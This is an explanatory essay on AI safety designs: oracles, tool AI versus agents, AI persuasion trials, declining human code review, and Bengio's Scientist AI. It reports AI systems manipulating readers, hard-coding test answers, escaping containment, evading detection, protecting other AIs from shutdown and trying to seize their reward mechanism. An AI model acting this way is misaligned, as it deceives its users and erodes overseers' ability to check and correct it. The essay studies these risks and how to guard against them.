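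Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when predictions were published, because publishing a correct counterfactual prediction makes the actual profit 30% higher than predicted.

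### What a counterfactual answer is good for

The design removes the system's incentive to influence people, but its forecasts still influence them. In our example, the newspaper prints a forecast of 10%, and 18% of depositors withdraw their money. A bank manager who relied on the forecast and held only enough cash for 10% of depositors would run out, even though the forecast was correct on its own terms.

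Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, turns this into a general objection. Anyone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the reply, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it rests on a false assumption. This is a good objection when someone needs to know what will actually happen, as the bank manager does, but it matters much less for warnings. "If nobody reads this, the dam will fail in March" is useful because the reader can now act to prevent the failure.

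The automated system also needs a precisely specified outcome, such as a share price in three months, and a source to look it up in. Asking whether a medical treatment will work gives useful information only if doctors test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. A question about 2050 would leave the oracle without feedback until 2050. Users must also accept that they will occasionally get no answer, at random, even when a hospital is asking about an approaching epidemic. The 2021 paper on counterfactual planning changes this part of the design by having erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning. Users then always get an answer, but the guarantee depends on the model.

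Asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure is risky because the first oracle may anticipate it. Suppose an erasure leaves the newspaper without a forecast and the editor turns to a second oracle. If the second oracle answers 0.1 and the newspaper prints it, 18% of depositors withdraw. A first oracle that anticipated this would have answered about 0.18, which already includes the effect of a forecast on readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prohibit asking a second oracle after an erasure. This rule seems hard to keep in an organisation where several departments have access to the same system and the question is urgent.

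Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead of choosing a single number. When several forecasts would come true, picking one is a decision about the world, which a capable system might learn to exploit. His rule fixes the answer in advance. For simple questions, and if people react to forecasts in a reasonably regular way, it gives the interval between the outcome without any information and the self-fulfilling forecast reached by starting from that outcome. For our bank, that is 0.1 to 0.5. Whichever number in this range depositors settle on, the resulting withdrawals also fall within it. The answer is honest, but a bank manager may find such a wide range hard to use.

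Hudson's solution is to use two competing predictors. Each predicts what would happen under every option, for example that the patient's risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A single predictor could raise its score by falsely predicting that extra care makes things worse. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the predictor would score highly when the patient died as predicted. With two predictors, each one's reward is its own accuracy score minus its rival's, so steering the hospital towards a more predictable death raises both scores equally and leaves the rewards unchanged. Hudson's main proofs assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, and his experiments used a toy environment, so it is not yet clear how well this would work with real doctors and imperfect models.

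### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. Its operators list outputs they believe are safe, and the oracle picks one. At the extreme, it can only answer yes or no, which makes it hard for the oracle to manipulate whoever reads the answer.

The list also helps to define the question. If the list has *n* companies and the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the operators can set the reward at (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With ten companies, the reward is 1 for the best choice, 5/9 for the fifth-best and 0 for the worst.

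Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose the bank's oracle may only answer 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If it published nothing, 0.1 would be exactly right. But publishing 0.1 leads to 0.18, publishing 0.9 leads to 0.82, and publishing 0.5 leads to exactly 0.5, so 0.5 still gets the highest reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limit and recommend asking only questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. A question about next week's rainfall would qualify, but one about which share will rise might not, since investors may buy whatever the oracle names.

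This oracle can handle vaguer questions than the counterfactual one because people act on its answer and then judge the results. For instance, a foundation might ask which research project on a short list is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. They allow the judgement to be entirely subjective, which makes the method flexible but means the reward depends on impressing the judges, and a project can impress people without being any good. The damage is at least limited to funding the wrong project from a list that the foundation drew up itself.

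The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. Suppose the operators are confident that any five-bit message (one of 32 possibilities) is harmless. They have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together these make a ten-bit message, which nobody has shown to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow such combinations only if people can check and reward each answer before asking for the next one. They also require that each reward depend only on the answer being rewarded, so that an oracle has no reason to spread a plan over several harmless-looking replies. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different sequences. An office that consulted its oracle daily would receive twenty answers within a month, and nobody could vet a million sequences beforehand.

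### How far text alone moves people

Armstrong and O'Rourke admitted that nobody knew how easy it would be to manipulate people through answers. Large trials have since measured how much a chatbot can change people's beliefs in a single conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. An average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5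 among people who disagreed at the start.

Telling a model to supply information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. But models were often less accurate when they gave more facts. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

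One of these experiments comes close to the kind of training that the counterfactual oracle rules out. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then had chatbots generate at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model, without anyone having to program rhetorical tricks.

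*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included four world debating champions and a group of professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

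| Persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved so slightly that it could have been chance. No individual human persuader in these attitude trials had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

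The researchers also slowed the AI down. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to roughly match the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. This is fairly direct evidence that limiting bandwidth weakens persuasion. The slowed-down AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, but Armstrong and O'Rourke had a much tighter limit in mind.

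The effects also extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. But these effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation study, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect was detectable after four and a half months.

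### From chatbots to more capable oracles

These trials establish that even a system that can only produce text can change what people believe, and can do so better than experts who had every reason to try hard. The systems persuaded people with a large number of factual claims, which is a problem for oracles because supplying factual claims is their entire job. A careful user might learn to notice flattery or emotional pressure, but participants were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' feeling that the other side had made things up.

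However, these results are weak evidence that an oracle could talk its operators into giving it more power. Moving a stranger's view of a government policy by 13 points on a scale is much easier than getting a trained operator to break a rule. Participants could give away at most a pound, and they had signed up for paid surveys, so they had little reason to be suspicious. The chatbots were also following instructions to persuade, so the results don't show whether an oracle would try it unprompted.

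Greater capability may increase an oracle's persuasiveness less than one would expect. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models trained with ten times as much computing power were only 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because their developers had trained them differently. Training methods therefore probably affect an oracle's persuasiveness more than its size does, at least within the range the experiments covered. Nobody knows whether this would hold for a system far more intelligent than its users.

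The trials may also understate the risk. Nearly all of the effect of a single conversation, lasting about 15 minutes, later faded, but an oracle's users would return every working day, perhaps for years, and would have good reason to trust it because it was usually right. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow. Testing this is probably the most useful remaining experiment for judging oracles.

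### True answers in the wrong hands

The danger described so far comes from an oracle whose answers serve a goal of its own. Even a perfectly honest oracle with no interest in influencing its readers would be dangerous if the person asking the questions misused its answers.

Suppose a speculator has bet on the collapse of a bank. He lists sixteen rumours and asks an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which one would cause the most withdrawals. The oracle correctly answers "eleven", which conveys four bits of information. He spreads that rumour and the bank fails. The oracle has no tools, no memory and no wish to harm anyone, and its answer came from a short list. None of these restrictions prevented the harm, because the speculator supplied the goal and acted on the answer.

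Refusing such questions is difficult because a bank regulator might ask the same thing about the same sixteen rumours to prepare a denial, and the true answer is the same whoever asks. Somebody therefore has to decide who may ask what, since the oracle's design doesn't settle that. Such rules also won't help much if a similar oracle is available elsewhere without them. Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that people with modest resources could train a small open model to be highly persuasive and so get around the safeguards on commercial models.

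Tightly controlling the best oracle creates its own risk, because whoever controls it will know things that nobody else does. The 2026 trials raise a similar concern about persuasion. Even if every political campaign had equal access to the most persuasive AI, the companies that built it could decide which positions it would argue for.

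## Systems that recommend while people act

An oracle answers questions and leaves the planning to the people who ask them. Tool AI also makes plans, and people only decide which ones to carry out. Its output can be as complex as its users can understand, so its safety depends heavily on them.

### A route planner for everything

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would consist of agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints his counterexample, Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to see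 another. The software isn't rewarded when drivers follow its advice, so it has no incentive to trick them.

Karnofsky compared the instructions behind a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given existing data *D*. An agent then executes *A*, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what *A* would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can write the summary step and leave out the execution step. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in most or all modern software. He also guessed, without much confidence, that intelligence in general works by considering and scoring actions before carrying any out.

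He considered this different from an oracle. The oracles he had read about were confined agents with goals that their operators had to restrain, whereas a tool would have no goal. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but that would be an ordinary error, and the user would see the alternatives on the screen.

Karnofsky was right that recommending can be separated from acting, at least in software. In a language-model agent, a programmer can delete the part of the scaffold that runs the model's chosen actions and display those actions instead. Unfortunately, the deleted code is short, and another programmer can put it back in an afternoon.

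### How the machine finds a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that most of the danger of advanced AI lies in the step "calculate the best action". Even a route planner can't check every route, so it uses heuristics to find good ones. More general problems have astronomically many possible actions, and the program has to invent promising candidates.

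Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and writing new software. A planner that could outdo them at such problems would need to do original research and write its own programs, which is much more than scoring a list of roads.

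The summary step is difficult too. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, its users can't verify by themselves that the protein will fold as promised. (A biologist today could check the folding with AlphaFold, but that means trusting a second machine.)

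Designers might therefore require plans that people understand, but the program would then choose explanations for their effect on the reader. A commenter on Karnofsky's critique imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the forecast accurate. The forecast is self-fulfilling, as in the bank run, but here it comes from a search for good plans.

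The main question is whether a program can find and describe plans without also optimising what its users believe. Yudkowsky showed that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify such a program, but he didn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent with the same planning ability. The patient in the example could have asked a doctor. Yudkowsky acknowledged that routing plans through a human has some benefit, though he had made little progress on saying precisely what it is.

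### Karnofsky's answers

Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to gather data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more where that would help. If some kinds of data collection went well, people could later let the tool do them without review. Others expected AI to improve itself until it became an agent. Karnofsky thought a tool could take part in such a process for a set number of rounds, and that the result would be a better tool.

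He was less convincing about competition. He argued that a programmer who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of greed, so the remedy was security measures against such people. He pictured a reckless minority releasing agents, but agents have since become the main product of large companies, whose customers ask for them.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more exact. He started from AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which would need unlimited computing power. Karnofsky's program would compute AIXI's best policy, then use fixed procedures with no goal to print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects. No part of the program would carry out the policy. If the policy looked destructive, people would change the program and run it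 again.

Yudkowsky objected that AIXI has no readable thoughts to print, because it predicts its sensory inputs with every possible kind of program and its plans are raw motor commands. A fixed procedure also cannot easily list a plan's effects, because every action has countless effects and the user cares about only a few. If a plan frees up space on a computer by erasing everyone's music, a useful summary has to mention the music, so whatever writes the summary needs some grasp of what people value.

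Karnofsky answered that programmers solve this problem all the time. Nobody could make sense of a printout of Google Maps' internal calculations, but the map on the screen shows the route clearly. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose recommendations were hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of finding out why it had recommended a film.

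Four years later, Karnofsky had moved much of the way towards his critics. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how he went from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. A longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives technical reasons for doubting tools. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. The loss of transparency is probably the bigger problem for his proposal, because developers can still choose to build tools when agents are easier, but users can't check a tool's reasoning if nobody knows how to display it.

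### Many small services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative to a general agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited resources, delivers its result and stops. Some services would develop and test new ones, so the collection could become extremely capable without any single system pursuing a long-term goal.

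Suppose a city wants a new metro line. In Drexler's arrangement, one AI service forecasts passenger numbers, several propose competing routes, another looks for flaws in each route, and another estimates costs. The council then chooses. Karnofsky needed a planner whose workings people could inspect. Drexler's arrangement requires less transparency, because rival services can criticise a plan even if nobody understands how it was produced.

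The arrangement has two weak points. Somebody has to pass the work from one service to the next, and if the city automates those handovers to save time, the services together become an agent. The critics also need to be independent. If every service runs on the same language model, the critic may miss the same flaws as the planner.

Drexler expected narrow services to win out economically despite the benefits of agency. The essayist Gwern Branwen expects agents to win out, and he makes the best-developed argument that AI tools will become agents.

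### What a person in the loop costs

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that customers want results more than advice. They want the profit from a trade rather than excellent advice about which share to buy for the next few microseconds, and they want to be at their destination rather than have directions to it. A machine that delivers the result will therefore tend to displace one that delivers advice, unless it is considerably worse at the job.

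He also argues from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, the system can never run more than twice as fast, however fast its computers become.

The same reasoning applies to any tool whose user approves each step. Let *M* be the machine's total working time, *n* the number of steps that need approval, and *r* the time a person takes to review one step. If the machine waits for each approval, the total time is

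*T* = *M* + *n* · *r*

Suppose a hospital wants 40 changes to its booking software. The machine spends three minutes on each change, and a programmer spends six minutes checking it. The table shows what happens when the machine becomes ten times faster, and when the hospital then cuts back on review.

| Arrangement | Machine time (minutes) | Review time (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
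| Original machine, 40 reviews | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Faster machine, 40 reviews | 12 | 240 | 252 |
| Faster machine, 4 reviews of 15 minutes each | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Faster machine, no review | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Making the machine ten times faster shortens the job by less than a third. More worryingly, it increases the temptation to drop the reviewer, because skipping review would now make the job 21 times faster, compared with three times for the original machine. Buying more machines doesn't help, since a programmer can still check only two such jobs in an eight-hour day.

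These figures leave out the benefit of catching mistakes, which is the reason for having a reviewer. Suppose one job in twenty contains a serious mistake, and the programmer catches 60% of those mistakes. Four hours of review per job are then worthwhile if a mistake would take more than 4 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about 133 hours of work, to fix. A muddled booking screen probably wouldn't take that much work, but a wrong drug dose certainly could. Review will therefore probably last longest where mistakes are damaging and hard to reverse. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from human review, but he thinks the pressure to drop it will always exist.

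A human reviewer can also become less useful as the machine improves. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players relied on the programs for most of the game and won by choosing well among their suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

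He makes a similar point about aviation, saying that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of accidents. This is weaker evidence, because accident statistics don't count the crashes that pilots prevented. Chess also suits his argument unusually well, since the rules define success exactly and a machine can practise without limit.

### What happened to review in software

Software development is a good place to study the bottleneck in human review, because AI writes code quickly and companies record who checks it. A developer typically submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change is added to the main program.

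Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative effect reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. The gains were smaller at stages closer to the finished product. According to MIT Sloan, developers using AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases.

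Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero the two go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. To see what 0.25 implies, take a standard production formula that gives AI effort *A* and human effort *H* equal weight, with both starting at 1:

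*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Raising *A* without limit raises output by only 26%, because human effort stays the same. The equal weights are illustrative, but any similar formula has a ceiling.

Review isn't the only limit, though. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use. Faster approval wouldn't have increased total use if people already had all the apps they wanted.

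He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company approached this target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

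Human review did not keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging.

The company doubled its output without a decline in measured quality, so much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have been good replacements. But reversals and quick fixes only capture mistakes that somebody notices. Neither figure would reflect an undiscovered security hole or a program that its own engineers no longer understand. Whether or not quality actually held up, the result is discouraging for the stability of tool AI, because human review declined after management set an output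 target, without anyone having to decide to abolish it.

A wider survey of code found a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and counted how many pull requests had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate held at about 80% for changes with no trace of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but that gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The rate fell much further, to below 30%, among people who run fleets of agents. It had been only about 50% for these people in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so review was already less common in this group.

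### A million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun shows what can replace the human reviewer. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer, and that this had contributed to recurring crashes. Rust automatically prevents many of these memory errors. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to translate the program. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate for an ordinary rewrite can turn into more than two years.

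Sumner did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows running Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who had early access to the model. He first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, agents working in parallel were interfering with each other's files, and he had to rewrite their instructions. At its peak, the system produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

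The change added more than a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed 2,000 hours to read them, or about a working year, which would have wiped out the gain. Sumner relied on other checks. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong and find out why. They caught, for example, code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. Bun also had a test suite with a million separate checks, which worked equally well for the old and new versions. Sumner watched the workflows and read their output for problems, but when he found one, he usually changed the process and reran it to redo the code.

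The new Bun seems to have worked well enough to release. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

Sumner made *n* in the review formula very small by checking the process and leaving the individual steps to machines. This is reasonable when there is an exact standard of success, as the old program provided here. A hospital's plan to reduce infections can't be checked against a million-part test suite. Even for Bun, the tests could show only that the new program worked in the cases they covered. They were still a more independent check than the reviewers, which were copies of the same model that wrote the code.

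### Learning by choosing

Gwern's other argument is that agency can improve intelligence itself, because an agent can choose what to learn from, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a new plastic fails. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree. A system that picks each temperature itself can test the midpoint of the remaining range every time, and it needs only ten tests because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed for an error of ε can fall from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

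Gwern finds the same advantage throughout machine learning. Systems do better when they choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and how to design their own networks. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves and then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level. Choosing its own actions also exposes gaps in what a system has learned. Experts avoid disastrous moves, so records of their play contain few of them, and a system that has learned only from those records may blunder badly in an unfamiliar position.

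He also offers a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and then performs exactly like a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof covers only performance, and being able to behave like a tool doesn't make an agent as safe as a system that is restricted to doing so.

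The evidence for the learning claim is strong, but Gwern concludes more from it than it supports. Many of his "actions" happen entirely inside a computation. A translation program that concentrates on one word of a sentence is making a choice, but it has no preferred state of the world and no means of bringing one about. The plastics laboratory could also keep its technician. The system recommends a temperature, the technician decides whether the test is safe and runs it, and after ten rounds they have the answer. When the system chooses well, a person has fewer steps to approve. Requiring human approval would be unworkable only in cases like AlphaGo's, where learning takes millions of games, and those games were played on a computer, where a bad move hurt nobody.

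In a reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted that people will build agents and that they will be useful, but argued that the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict static data. His example was GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. By his figures, 99.9% of the computation went into the predictor, and a light adapter then turned it into a chatbot. If he is right, an agent's intelligence comes mostly from the predictor inside it, which is a tool.

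Developments since 2025 have weakened the numerical part of this reply. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as "pretraining scale", which is much more than a light adapter. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers also generates much of its own training data, roughly as AlphaGo did. Barak's underlying point still partly holds, because this training starts from a predictor. A model that had learned nothing from static data would almost never solve a hard problem, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

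This matters for safety even if people use the finished model as a tool. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Without the ability to run code, such a model could still suggest code like this, and the user would have to notice that it did nothing except pass the tests. Karnofsky's tool had no goals because programmers would write its instructions by hand, but developers no longer build the leading systems that way.

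### A plan that includes the planner

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle proposals, raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). When people ask a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may well be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, then, one of the best plans is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan becomes better as the tool becomes smarter.

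This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or it might have people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong writes of the tool being "motivated" to bring this about, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A tool that was only searching for the most effective plan could find one like this, as a route planner finds a motorway.

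One commenter replied that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells, and that a tool told to do one thing and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest making it an agent. He admitted that he had shown this only for a toy case, and that working out how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

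In its simple form the problem seems manageable. A hospital that asks how to reduce infections and receives the answer "connect this system to the ward records and let it run" can say no. It could also exclude in advance any plan that gives the system new powers. It is much harder to keep people from coming to rely on constant advice, because no single recommendation looks wrong. Armstrong's argument now hardly depends on the tool's recommendations, because companies worked out for themselves that letting the AI carry out the plan is often the most effective plan.

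### Approving what one cannot judge

The safety of tool AI depends on a person's decision to accept or reject a plan. That decision improves safety only if the person is more likely to reject a bad plan than a good one.

Suppose 5% of a tool's plans are seriously bad. A competent reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the good plans and correctly rejects 60% of the bad ones. About 2.1% of the plans this reviewer approves are bad, less than half the original rate. A reviewer who can't follow the plans also rejects 2% of the good ones, but only 10% of the bad ones. About 4.6% of the plans this second reviewer approves are bad, almost the same as with no review. The two reviewers would be hard to tell apart by their overall approval rates, which are about 95% and 98%.

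Expertise does not fully protect reviewers from wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%. All of them were qualified to read the scans, but seeing a suggestion first changed how they read them.

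A reviewer would be worse off with a superhuman plan, because checking it more carefully wouldn't help. Training on people's approval already teaches language models to flatter, and it can make this problem worse, because a bad plan that looks good gets the same reward as a good one. The reviewer's 60% could fall towards 10% even if the reviewer didn't change.

The obvious remedy is to give reviewers their own AI assistance, which programmers have already done. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide the review, and 89% reported checking whether AI comments on the changes were valid. Interviews suggested that the growing volume of code may have pushed people to use AI for review. This assistance can work well when it points to a particular line that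 the reviewer can read, but it works less well when it supplies a summary and the reviewer approves that.

Approval has some value even when the person giving it can't judge the plan. It slows things down, records who was responsible, and gives people a chance to stop for reasons unrelated to the plan's quality, such as having changed their minds about the goal. An organisation can measure whether approval also catches bad plans. Airports test their security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage. A hospital or software company could similarly mix known bad proposals with real ones and count how many of the bad ones its reviewers approve.

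## Predictors trained to have no goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. It is meant to be a system that has never been rewarded for getting plans approved, so a reviewer who can't judge another AI system's plan could ask it for a second opinion. The proposal, which contains no equations, describes a model of the world that generates theories to explain data and a component that answers questions from those theories. Scientist AI would help human scientists, check what AI agents propose to do, and help people build more intelligent AI safely.

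LawZero's 2026 paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tries to prove that training a single predictor is very unlikely to make it dangerous. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its answers. Earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a system that already had goals, whereas LawZero wants to train one that never acquires any.

### Goals that nobody chose

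Bengio and colleagues trace implicit agency to both stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way. In the second, it earns rewards for the effects of its answers. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) reports that AI agents have recently escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on cyber attacks to pursue goals nobody had specified.

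It isn't clear which stage of training is more harmful. In a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Bengio mentioned experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He could not see how this would help a system earn rewards, but it is a very human thing to do, so he suspects the systems learned it by imitating people. That is a reasonable guess, though training that rewarded copies of a model for working together might have a similar effect.

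A system could also learn to seize control of the mechanism that rewards it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that a leading AI developer had seen one model try this and fail. A system that succeeded would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would end the rewards.

### Separating claims from facts

Scientist AI would learn from the same raw text as a language model, but software would first relabel the text in a process called contextualisation. Each record becomes either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, and proven statements. A communication act records that a particular source said something, and when and where.

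The predictor's training text is rewritten to state who said what. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. Similarly, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards becomes a statement that the society's website claimed this in 2025. The predictor can then learn from the claim, including about flat-earthers, without treating it as a fact about physics.

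In doubtful cases, the software labels a record as a communication act, so even most scientific theories get that label. According to Bengio, engineers would choose one label for each source and wouldn't have to check individual sentences. Bengio and colleagues specify what this software must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

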